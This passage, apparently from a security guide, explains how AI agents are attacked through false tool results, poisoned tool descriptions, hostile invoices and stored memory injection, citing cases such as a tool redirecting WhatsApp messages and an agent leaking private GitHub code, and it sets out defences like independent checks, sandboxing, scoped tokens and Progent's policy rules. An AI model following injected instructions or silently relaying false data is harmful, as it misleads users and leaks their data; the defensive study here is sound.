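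An agent can therefore be designed so that injected text can't add actions when the user's request determines the steps in advance. When the steps depend on outside information, the agent needs an independent way to verify that information. For a refund, it could look up the approval in the company's expense system, provided the sender of the email can't change the records there.

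## Checking tool results for false data

An agent can check an email's claim about a refund by looking up the refund in the expense system. It needs the same kind of check when a tool silently returns a false result, because defences that look for commands can't catch a false figure that contains no instructions. Provenance labels and pinning don't show whether a figure is true either, and Chen and colleagues' ProbeID can't detect a tool that was wrong from the start.

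### The right figure for the wrong store

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) give the example of a user who asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000. The tool returns $450,000 for Store A, with no error message. A range check, which rejects values outside set limits, can't catch this error because the amount is correct. The agent has to check which store the amount belongs to.

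Tao and Yin built a benchmark called ToxicBench to test agents on errors like this. The agent does each task twice, once with accurate tools and once with a program that runs the real tool and then alters its result. The source tables stay intact, so the agent could still find the correct answer in the original rows. Some alterations change a number, for example by multiplying a total, dividing by the wrong quantity or ignoring a filter. Others change what a number means, for example by swapping two stores, exchanging the meanings of two columns or supplying an outdated guide to the data.

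A wrong final answer doesn't reveal whether the agent failed to check or checked and still got it wrong. ToxicBench therefore classifies the runs in which the agent received a false result:

| Measure | What the agent did | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | Neither reported a problem nor checked | The false one |
| Validated poison adoption | Made a new, relevant check | The false one |
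| Recovery | Reported a problem, checked, or both | The correct one |

A check counts if it produces new evidence, even if that evidence is also false. Writing "verified" without looking anything up does not count.

### How often agents accept false data

Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. The last two columns cover only the runs in which the agent received a false result.

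| Framework | Success, accurate tools | Success, altered results | Blind compliance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% | 32% |

Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. These figures include the 14% to 26% of runs in which the agent never made a call that the program could alter, so the effect on agents that received a false result was larger.

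Other models also did worse with altered results. On 34 numerical tasks in LangGraph, the success rate fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, 38% for Qwen3.6-35B and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents blindly accepted 55% of swapped labels on average but none of the exchanged column meanings.

These tasks were easier to check than most real work. The tables were synthetic, and those for the numerical tasks had only 4 to 12 rows, so an agent could read a whole table in one call. An audit also flagged 204 of the altering program's 3,319 recorded changes, most often because the program had changed the wrong number. Excluding those changes made little difference to the rates of blind compliance.

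*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses nine real e-commerce workflows and inputs from production logs. The researchers placed 167 errors partway through recorded workflows and let ten recent models finish the work. The errors imitate the effects of ordinary software changes. In one example, an updated profile tool labels a user's interest as "blockchain" because one video mentioned fan tokens, although the user mainly watches local football.

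The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with correct values, but only 28% to 40% with silent errors. When the failure was open, such as an error message in place of the value, they completed 51% to 56%. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, noticed only 34% of the silent errors.

Agents often failed a task even after noticing an error. Those that noticed one completed 39% of tasks if they did not call the source tool again and 66% if they did. Agents could recover by calling again because the researchers had designed every error to disappear when the agent repeated the original call. Some agents obtained usable data but then handled it incorrectly, for example by merging two topics when the instructions said to choose one.

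Researchers have known since at least 2024 that models trust faulty tools too much. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could detect wrong outputs that came without an error signal. According to the summary in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), models often accepted answers from a deliberately faulty calculator, and a short warning in the prompt helped them detect errors.

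However, a warning may not improve the final answer much. Zhang and colleagues told three models to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and consider whether to check it. All three noticed more errors and called the source tool again more often, but they completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

### What a second attempt achieves

Tao and Yin compared four ways of working on the same 118 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In this test, the program altered only the first suitable result.

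| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 16.9 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 35.9 seconds |
| One attempt, then a second told to verify the first answer | 90% | 33.6 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% | 39.8 seconds |

An ordinary second attempt worked best but roughly doubled the time. Part of the gain may have come from better data, because the program made only one alteration, usually before the second attempt began. Tao and Yin could not determine how much of the gain this explained. The second attempt would not have this advantage if a tool always returned the same false figure.

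The comparison also probably makes explicit verification look worse than it is. On a set of 20 tasks, ten of them from the 118, the scoring software gave the verification method 80% because it failed to recognise some correct answers. Two human judges gave the method 100%, the same as two ordinary attempts. The software's scores are therefore weak evidence that an instruction to verify does harm, though they are still good evidence that a second attempt helps after a temporary error.

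Tao and Yin then controlled what the agent received on its second attempt. They wrote 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle rentals, and the agent got all 24 wrong when the requested figure was false. On the second attempt, the agent either started afresh or reviewed its earlier work, and it received the requested figure again. They ran each question twice per condition.

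| Second-stage figure | Fresh attempts correct | Reviews correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| False | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The false condition altered only the requested figure. The original rows and all other calculations remained accurate, so an agent that received a false average could have run a query that divided the sum by the count. No agent successfully made any such query in the 96 runs with a false second figure. The agents failed because they accepted the repeated answer.

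In another test, the program could alter results repeatedly, with a probability of 25% to 100% for each suitable result. The scorer found that the agent checked and still adopted the false answer in 101 of 1,572 runs (6.4%), or 9.6% of the 1,054 runs in which the agent received false data. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check also returned altered data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the scorer could confirm that the check contained the correct answer in only one of them. There is therefore little sign that the agents ignored good evidence.

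### Unsuitable investments

An agent's usual quality score can also stay the same when its tools return false data. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed financial advice conversations for ten users, with 23 decisions each. Seven models recommended stocks using a market data tool and a news tool. Each conversation ran once with accurate data and once with manipulated data.

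The main manipulation reversed a risk score $r$ on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$r' = 6 - r$$

Tesla, a speculative stock with a risk score of 5, then appeared to have a score of 1, the safest. The researchers also changed other risk figures to match, added misleading headlines and presented a high-risk fund as safe.

With manipulated data, 65% to 93% of the models' turns included a stock too risky for the user. These figures overstate the effect of the manipulation, because the rate was already 46% to 78% with accurate data. The models had only ten stocks to choose from, and a turn counted if it included even one unsuitable stock.

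The standard quality score barely changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.744 with accurate data to 0.723 with manipulated data. Each stock gets the same grade for every user, so replacing a safe stock with a risky one of similar grade does not lower the score, even when the user is a cautious investor. When the researchers gave unsuitable stocks no credit, the models kept only 51% to 74% of their original scores. An operator who monitors an advice agent should therefore measure whether the advice suits each user, using risk data that does not come from the agent's tools.

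None of the replies in 1,563 manipulated turns openly questioned the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the reversed scores in about 5 of its 230 turns but used them anyway. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later account of the research covering eight models, describes two attempted fixes. Asking the model to check its own work failed because the model read the same manipulated data. Comparing the data with the model's own knowledge flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns but did not make the recommendations more suitable overall.

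A comparison with trusted risk scores caught every full reversal. But it allowed a difference of one point, so it missed smaller changes, and it could not assess headlines. Wu and colleagues regard these subtler attacks as the realistic threat, but their evidence that misleading headlines affect recommendations is weak. On a scale where 0 means identical recommendations, misleading headlines alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's recommendations by 0.176, but two sessions with accurate data differed by 0.174 to 0.230 for the models the researchers reached through online services, including Claude.

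### Sources that fail separately

Tao and Yin distinguish three ways a check can be independent. It can avoid copying the earlier result, use a new calculation, or draw on a different original source. ToxicBench requires only the first two. None of its 133 original tasks offered a different source, so it can't measure how much that would help.

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial assistant that checks whether every number in an answer appears in the evidence it has collected. When a user asked about NVIDIA's revenue, the assistant gave figures for AMD, another chip company, under NVIDIA's name because a data component had read a sample file. The answer passed the check because the figures matched the evidence, and nothing compared the company in the evidence with the company in the question.

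The researchers then altered one figure in the evidence for a set of questions about company filings. With the small model Mistral-7B, checking the answer against the altered evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking it against the original passage caught 77%. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, the rates were 68% and 90%. The researchers describe this as an upper-bound test, so a real system that first has to find the right passage would probably catch fewer errors.

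Asking the same model several times was not a reliable check. Agreement among Mistral-7B's answers rose from 0.55 to 0.59 while their accuracy fell from 50% to zero.

Adding more tools helps only if most of them are sound. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents that classify network traffic using four detection tools. The study compared several ways of combining the tools' answers when some tools gave the same wrong label. It also used a check that compared the raw traffic with known examples, without relying on the tools.

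| Corrupted tools | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-7B alone | Independent check as an extra vote | Independent check tests the tools' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 71% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 31% | 29% | 86% | 100% |
| 3 of 4 | 0% | 7% | 53% | 83% |

In the last column, a fixed rule used the independent check to choose between the leading answers, and gave no answer if the check supported neither. This worked well partly because the check was always right in the main test. When Zhang scrambled 5% to 30% of its reference labels, the check's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. The system then repeated the check's mistakes, even when all four tools were correct. When no more than one tool was corrupted, counting the check as one vote among several was safer. An operator should therefore measure a reference source's accuracy before letting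 it overrule the tools.

### A checking procedure

These results suggest a procedure with four steps.

1. Decide which results matter. A result needs checking if a wrong value would change a payment, a recommendation or another important action. In *RITE*, a language model judged that 146 of the 167 errors would change the outcome. The exceptions included an average watch time of 64 seconds reported as 77, or the reverse, when the only question was whether it exceeded 60. It is better to check early, because agents completed fewer tasks when the error came near the start of a workflow.
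2. Find a separate source. It should not share the tool's server, database or data supplier, and the tool's operator should not be able to change it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a library of scientific tools, points out that an error can arise anywhere in the chain from the agent to the underlying tool. Two tools with different names may share most of that chain. Provenance records can help to reveal this.
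3. Compare the whole record, including what the value refers to.
4. Stop if the sources conflict. The surrounding software should block the action until someone has resolved the difference.

For the third step, the software can store each result as an entity $e$, a quantity $q$, a period $t$, a unit $u$ and a value $v$. If a prime marks the second source's record, the rule is

$$\text{accept} \iff (e,q,t,u)=(e',q',t',u') \;\wedge\; |v-v'|\le\varepsilon$$

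The operator sets the permitted difference $\varepsilon$ in advance. It can be zero for an account number or a fixed risk score, but may need to be larger for a revenue figure to allow for rounding or late returns. The software should ignore any confidence score that the tool supplies, since a compromised tool can report any score.

Ordinary code can apply this rule to structured data, but free text is harder to check. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested automatic rules on faults based on real incidents. The rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. A person may have to compare important passages of text with the original documents.

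Code should also make the final decision to stop, because a model can misread a correct check. In an earlier version of Zhang's system, a language model adopted the corrupted label in 307 cases even though the independent check favoured the right one. In 88% of those cases, the model's explanation cited the check as support for the wrong label.

### The store example, checked

Suppose a retailer's agent prepares a bonus for the manager of the store with the highest third-quarter revenue. The sales tool has swapped two stores' figures, returning $450,000 for Store A and $410,000 for Store B. A wrong answer would send the bonus to the wrong person, so the result needs checking. The retailer also has an accounting ledger on another server, which staff compile from bank deposits. The sales tool's operator has no access to the ledger.

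| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Is $450,000 within the normal range? | Passes |
| Does the sales tool give the same answer again? | Passes |
| Do the two stores' revenues add up to the ledger's total of $860,000? | Passes |
| Does $450,000 appear in the ledger for that quarter? | Passes |
| Does the ledger give $450,000 for Store A in that quarter? | Fails, because it gives $410,000 |

Only the last check compares the amount and the store together. The accountants allow a difference of 1% for late returns, and this one is almost 10%, so the software blocks the bonus and shows an employee both records. The ledger could also be wrong, so the employee checks the till receipts from both stores before approving a payment.

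The comparison would have passed if the ledger had imported its figures from the sales system, because both would then contain the same mistake. The operator therefore has to ask the accountants where the ledger gets its figures before relying on it. If the retailer has no separate record, someone should confirm the store's revenue by hand before the agent prepares the bonus.

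## Limiting what a misled agent can do

The retailer could block the bonus because it had a second record to check against. Often there is no such record, and some hostile text will get past any filter or label, so an operator should also plan for an agent that is already following an attacker's instructions. The damage then depends on what the agent has access to. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

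Limiting the damage involves containing the tool's code and, separately, restricting the calls a misled model can make. A sandbox can contain the code, but the tool's descriptions and results still go to the model. The table applies both kinds of limit to attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Sandbox around the bad tool | Limits on the agent's calls |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious local server copies the user's SSH key | Can stop it | No effect, because the model makes no call |
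| The trivia tool's description redirects WhatsApp messages | No effect | Can stop it by restricting recipients |
| postmark-mcp adds a hidden recipient | Stops it only if something inspects the outgoing email | No effect, because the model's call is correct |
| A poisoned definition makes the agent look up Tesla | No effect | Stop it only if a rule fixes the stock symbol |

### Containing the code

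The NSA advises operators to treat every tool execution as potentially high-risk and to isolate each tool with the operating system's security features. On Linux, seccomp limits the requests a program can make to the system's core, while AppArmor and SELinux limit the files and other resources it can use. AppContainers do a similar job on Windows. Isolating each tool also makes it harder for an attacker who controls one tool to take over the others.

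The NSA applies the same principle, least privilege, to the agent's own processes. If a server doesn't need sensitive files or the internal network, the operator should explicitly deny it access to them. A local weather server, for example, needs only its own program files, perhaps a temporary folder, and a connection to one weather service. If it can access only those, a malicious version can't read the user's SSH keys or the settings files that hold other servers' credentials. Similarly, a tool that reads invoices needs only read access to one folder.

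To control outgoing network traffic, the NSA recommends a filtering proxy, such as Squid or tinyproxy, or a data loss prevention system. The sandbox blocks direct connections, so the tool must send every request through the proxy, which allows only listed addresses and methods. The weather server could then fetch forecasts from one address but not upload files to another.

An address list that lets an email tool contact its email service can't block unwanted emails sent through that service. The extra copies sent by postmark-mcp would probably have gone out this way, along with the legitimate emails. A data loss prevention system examines the contents of messages, so it could catch an unexpected recipient or a confidential document if it can read the traffic before encryption.

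The client needs network limits too. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a client that logs in to a server may first fetch web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply an internal address, and the client then contacts a machine that outsiders can't reach, such as the service that issues credentials to programs in a cloud data centre. Sandboxing the malicious server doesn't help, because the client makes the request. For clients that run in a data centre, the document recommends blocking private address ranges, applying the same checks to redirects, and considering an outgoing proxy. It advises against writing custom address checks, because attackers can write an address in forms that simple checks miss.

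### Two flaws in how programs start

A tool can also do harm before the model reads any of its output, if an attacker can make the surrounding software start a program. MCP Inspector, which developers use to test tool servers, includes a proxy that starts server programs on the developer's machine. According to *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions before 0.14.1 did not authenticate requests to this proxy, so an outsider could use it to run commands. GitHub rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

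heise online's *AI developer tool MCP Inspector* explains that accepting connections only from the same computer did not protect MCP Inspector, because a public website could make the developer's own browser send the request. Version 0.14.1 added session tokens and a check on where each connection comes from. A sandbox would have limited what the attacker's commands could reach, but only authentication could stop them from running.

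The other possible flaw is that MCP's official software kits normally start a local server by running a command that the application supplies, usually from a configuration file. OX Security warns in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026) that an application which lets outsiders influence this configuration also lets them run commands. OX ran commands on six live platforms, and its work led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, but the number an attacker could exploit may be much lower.

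OX wanted Anthropic to make the kits run only commands from an approved list. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected and that developers are responsible for cleaning the input. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's only apparent response was to update its security guidance to recommend caution.

Anthropic has a point, since this function is meant to start a program, and a developer who fixes the command in advance avoids the problem. But so many products made the same mistake that a safer default seems worth some inconvenience. The list would have to cover arguments as well as programs. One affected product, Upsonic, already had a list of permitted programs, but it failed because it did not sufficiently restrict their arguments.

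Until the kits change, operators can let users choose only from complete commands that someone has already reviewed. They should also keep the configuration where the agent can't edit it. OX found that hostile text could cause commands to run in the code editor Windsurf without any action by the user. OX also advises against exposing these services to the internet, and against giving a server full disk access or a command shell unless its job requires them.

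Some clients install a local server with one click. Model Context Protocol's *1024 mcp client security requirements for local server* requires such clients to first show the exact, full command, including its arguments. This gives a knowledgeable user a chance to spot a strange command, though many users won't know what a normal one looks like.

### One token for private and public code

Even if every tool runs in a perfect sandbox, the model can still misuse tools that work properly. How much harm it can do depends largely on those tools' credentials.

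In May 2025, Invariant Labs published an attack on agents that used GitHub's MCP server, which acts on the user's behalf in GitHub's code repositories. The NSA attributes the problem to blanket access, in which a single grant from the user could let the tools read and write in every repository, public or private. A misled agent could therefore use the permissions it had been granted to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one, without the user realising.

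A token that covers 20 private and 5 public repositories gives an agent 20 × 5 = 100 ways to leak data from a private repository to a public one. Replacing it with 25 separate tokens doesn't reduce that number if the same agent holds them all, because the model can read with one token and write with another. The operator has to limit the agent's access during each task. To fix a bug in one private repository, the agent needs a token for that repository only. If it also has to consult public code, it can do so without permission to write there.

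Tokens should also expire quickly. MCP servers often accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. As of the NSA's May 2026 guidance, the core specification did not require token expiry or regular replacement, so operators had to arrange both themselves. A one-hour token limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy, but it gives much less protection against a misled agent, which may need only a few seconds to do damage.

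Each server should have its own token. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them or passing a client's token on to another service. Otherwise, an attacker who took over one server could use the tokens it received to enter other services.

### Checking arguments

A token with narrow permissions can still permit a harmful call. For example, an email token that allows sending usually allows sending to anyone. The software therefore needs to check each call's arguments before the tool runs.

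The NSA recommends checking every tool call against a defined schema, expected ranges and the setting in which the tool will use the data. The check should reject missing fields, malformed values and oversized inputs. In the NSA's example, an agent uses a mathematics tool. The sum and its answer both look valid, but an attacker has changed a separate "context" parameter so that the program reads or writes files, which a check on the numbers alone would miss.

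The operator should write these limits independently of the tool's schema, because a malicious server can write a schema that permits the attack. The number-adding tool in Invariant Labs' first experiment had an extra text parameter for the stolen files, so the harmful call fitted its schema. A separate rule for addition would have allowed only two numbers.

The NSA also recommends blocking or restricting values of uncertain origin when they pass from one component to another. For example, an agent should not automatically send email to an address that appears only in the text of an invoice.

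### How Progent enforces rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks every tool call against explicit rules. The system sits between the agent and its tools, so it can block a call after the model has written it. AG2's attack rate was low for a similar reason, but its calls failed because of how the framework happened to execute them.

Each rule specifies a tool, conditions on its arguments, and whether to allow or forbid calls that meet those conditions. A rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called alice, for example. A call $c$ to tool $t$ may run under this condition:

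$$\text{run } c \iff \left(\neg\,\exists R \in F_t : R(c)\right) \wedge \left(\exists R \in A_t : R(c)\right)$$

$F_t$ and $A_t$ are the sets of forbidding and allowing rules for the tool, and $R(c)$ means that the call meets the rule's conditions. Progent allows a call only if no forbidding rule matches it and at least one allowing rule does, so it blocks a call that matches no rule.

A rule can also specify whether, after blocking a call, Progent stops the agent, asks the user, or returns a message explaining the problem so that the agent can continue the task another way. Ordinary code decides whether to allow or block each call, so hostile text can't change that decision by persuading a model. Unlike CaMeL's policies, these rules check only the call itself, not where each argument came from.

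People write the permanent rules. A company might forbid emails to outside addresses, and a developer or user can add restrictions but can't override a higher-priority rule. Nobody could write suitable rules in advance for every request, so a language model writes the rest from the user's request and the list of tools. The model can also propose changes when the agent learns something new.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to find that email. The rules then change as follows:

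| What the agent reads | Proposed change | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is alice | Allow Slack messages only to alice | Takes effect automatically |
| Another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox | Allow sending email, if the text misleads the model that writes the rules | Needs approval |

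An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for all possible values, compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The agent's permissions can shrink automatically but can't grow without approval. This guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the initial policy, and it gives no protection if a person or an automatic setting approves every request.

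### Results and costs

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. Attacks aimed at the updating process raised the success rate only slightly.

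Progent also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted attacks fairly well, by cutting the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. However, the evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the user's task requires. It also doesn't check the agent's written answers, so it would let an agent report a false revenue figure, for example.

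These attacks arrived through tool results. Poisoned tool descriptions are a harder test because the model that writes the first policy reads them in the list of tools. Shi and colleagues, the separate team that designed Tool-Guard, tested Progent on GPT-4o with descriptions written to mislead the policy-writing model.

| Area | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, Progent |
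|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 56.3% | 25.0% | 93.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 100.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Office | 5.0% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| All | 32.0% | 19.6% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

The attack in the travel tasks was to reserve a hotel for the attacker. Many travel tasks legitimately involve hotels, which may be why Progent blocked so few of these attacks. Under attack, the share of all tasks the agent completed fell from 48.5% to 13.4%.

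The two teams' results differ so much, even in runs without an attack, that they probably used different settings. The Tool-Guard team also cites Progent under an earlier title, so it may have tested a version without the solver's check. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) seems to describe such a version, and warns that hostile tool results could cause that version's update mechanism to loosen the rules. It also stresses that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

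An operator who may face poisoned tool descriptions should write the rules for dangerous tools by hand and let the model only add restrictions, because a model that has read the attacker's text should not decide, for example, who may receive money.

Letting a model write the rules also uses more tokens. In Tool-Guard's measurements on GPT-4o-mini, running AgentDojo without attacks took 3.07 million tokens with Progent, more than three times as many as with no defence, although the agent took only about 1.2 times as long. Handwritten rules should avoid most of the extra tokens, because code can check them without calling a model.

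A user can add Progent to an existing agent by sending its traffic through a proxy, but the proxy doesn't cover built-in tools that don't use MCP, which might include a code editor's own command shell. Developers can cover these tools by adding a few lines to the agent's code.

### An agent that reads invoices

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices from suppliers and emails them about missing details. One tool reads files from the invoice folder. Another sends an email to a single recipient, with optional attachments. The company keeps a list of approved addresses that the agent can't edit. An administrator writes two rules for the email tool, shown here in a simplified form of Progent's notation:

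```
forbid send_email when { not (to in approved) }, fallback: request user inspection
allow  send_email when { attachments.length == 0 }
```

The agent then tries to send four emails:

| Email | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A question about a missing order number, to an approved supplier | Goes out |
| A summary of unpaid invoices, to an address in a hostile invoice | Stops, and an employee reviews it |
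| A question to a genuine supplier that has just changed its address | Stops, and an employee reviews it |
| A summary of other suppliers' invoices, to an approved supplier | Goes out |

The rule blocks the attacker's address even if the attacker has fully convinced the model to use it. It also blocks the supplier's new address, because it can't distinguish a genuine change from a fraudulent one. The employee can confirm the change by calling the supplier on a number from the company's own records, not one from the invoice, and then add the new address to the list. If the agent could add addresses itself, a hostile invoice could lead it to add the attacker's address before using it.

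The last email is a leak that the rules don't catch, like the one in Microsoft's finance scenario. The company could reduce this risk by starting a new session for each supplier and giving the agent only that supplier's invoices. It could also replace free text with a fixed template, so that the agent chooses only the invoice number and the missing detail.

The rules also depend on the email tool's design. If the tool had CC and BCC fields, the administrator would have to restrict those too. If the tool's code were malicious, it could add a recipient after the check, as postmark-mcp did.

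### What confirmation can catch

When a rule blocks a call, or no rule covers it, the software can ask a person whether to allow it. The usual dialog shows the proposed action but not the text that led the model to propose it. In the WhatsApp attack, the user saw a request to send a message but no sign that the trivia tool's description had prompted it. Even if the dialog had been complete and readable, the user would have had to spot the problem from the recipient and the message alone.

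The Progent experiments give some idea of how much an approver's care matters, but they simulated only the extremes. When everything was approved automatically, 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. None succeeded with manual approval, but Shi, He and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who also checked the first policy and would refuse unrestricted access to sensitive tools. The gap is small because the first policy had already blocked nearly all the attacks. The experiments didn't measure how often a busy employee would approve a harmful call.

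Nor did the researchers measure fatigue. Only 6% of the policy updates needed approval, which they consider a low burden, but the burden also depends on how much work the agent does. Suppose an agent handles 40 tasks a day and proposes five updates per task. At the same 6% rate, it would ask

$$40 \times 5 \times 0.06 = 12$$

questions a day. If it also made five tool calls per task and needed confirmation for each one, it would ask 200. It is easy to believe that people would read 12 requests more carefully than 200, although the experiments provide no evidence either way.

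Because people have limited attention, their review is best reserved for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as paying an invoice, deleting records, publishing private code or emailing a new address. A mistake in one of these can do far more harm than a few minutes' delay for a check. Rules can handle routine calls, including most reading, without asking for approval. The software can also allow time to cancel some actions, for example by holding an approved email for ten minutes before sending it.

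For the remaining questions, the dialog should show the full recipient and content, and where each important value came from. The employee in the invoice example might well click "approve" if asked only whether to email a certain address. If the dialog also showed that the address came from an invoice and was not on the supplier list, the employee would have a reason to check by phone.

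## Keeping contamination from outlasting the session

An employee who refuses an agent's suspicious action stops that action, but the text that caused it may already be somewhere the agent will read in a later session. Disconnecting the tool keeps new text out and ending the session clears the context, but neither removes what the agent has saved.

### Where tool text survives

| Place | How the text gets there | When an agent reads it again |
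|---|---|---|
| Conversation summary | The application shortens a long transcript | When the conversation continues |
| Long-term memory | The agent saves a fact or preference | At the start of a session, or when a search finds it |
| Shared files | The agent writes a note, report or spreadsheet | When any agent opens the file |
| Settings and instruction files | The agent edits them | When the program starts |
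| Another agent's input | The agent hands over part of its work | At once, and again if the second agent saves it |

Text saved to an agent's memory often loses the record of where it came from. *MemHarmBench* (2026) warns that an agent may keep an outside instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original content is gone. *MemSecBench* (2026) says that summarising or merging memories can change content that matters for safety, and that a rule can lose the condition that limited it. For example, "the invoice says to use this account" might become "use this account". Inspecting the tool at that point won't reveal the problem.

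Some agents keep their memory in ordinary files, which they load at the start of every session and can edit themselves. *Bad Memory* (2026) cites a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's global memory files and a command that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes persisted across all projects and sessions, even after the computer restarted.

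### Stored injection

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often hostile text survives from one session to the next. They built an agent with memory, a file system and 14 tools, and wrote 486 test cases about shopping, travel and finance. In each case, the agent first received a hostile request and could save something from it. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept only the saved data, and started a new session with a harmless user request.

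The attack had to pass three stages. If $N$ is the number of attempts, $N_W$ the number in which the agent saved the text, $N_I$ the number in which the text later entered the context, and $N_A$ the number in which it changed the agent's behaviour as intended, the overall success rate is

$$\frac{N_A}{N} = \frac{N_W}{N} \times \frac{N_I}{N_W} \times \frac{N_A}{N_I}$$

The average across all five models was 41.9%. The shopping tasks show how differently the models reached their overall rates:

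| Model | Saved | Entered the later context, if saved | Took effect, if in context | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

GLM-5.1 often didn't save the hostile text, but acted on it whenever it reached a later session. An operator using that model would gain most from controlling what enters memory. Llama saved nearly everything but was much less likely to act on it later, possibly because it is a small model that makes less use of its context.

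Saved text returned every time when it was in files that the agent always loads, and about half the time when the agent had to search for it. In 79.4% of the cases where saved text didn't return, the agent hadn't searched, so the text could still have returned during another task. It therefore makes sense to let only people edit the files that load automatically.

Attacks that introduced a false fact took effect in 73.6% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for those that changed an action and 6.8% for those that changed a preference. A false fact doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a tool that returns a false result with no sign of error could do lasting damage in the same way. Important values need an independent check before the agent saves them, as well as before it acts on them.

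Xie and colleagues also tested four detectors. The best, PIGuard, flagged 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and 36.2% when it reappeared. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which had caught about a third of the injected instructions in Choi and colleagues' test, flagged none when the text first arrived and 0.4% when it reappeared.

These rates don't apply directly to compromised tools, because the hostile text arrived as a request, and a model may be less likely to save text from a tool result. Also, none of the five models was a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

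### Memory that records its sources

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act when the agent saves a memory, retrieves it or uses it. Retrieval usually ranks memories by similarity to the current task, regardless of whether their source is trustworthy. According to *Ground Truth First* (2026), Lin and colleagues concluded in a survey that checks at retrieval or use aren't enough, and that systems must record sources and versions when they store a memory.

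*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches such a record, in which a signed entry would link back to the user's request, the planning step and the tool call that produced it, and would carry a label like those in CaMeL. If an operator later found that a session had been compromised, the system could quarantine everything it had saved from that session. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) presents a simpler system that records who created each memory, which protocol it came through, how trusted its creator was at the time, and every later change.

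The best evidence that these records help comes from a recovery test in *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations. The test put 30 poisoned entries into an agent's memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it. Each method received a score

$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

where $ER$ measures how much of the poison the method removed, $UR$ how much useful memory it kept, and $RR$ how well it prevented the poison from returning. Doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison, and wiping the memory scores zero because it keeps nothing useful. A method that achieved 0.8 on all three measures would score 0.64.

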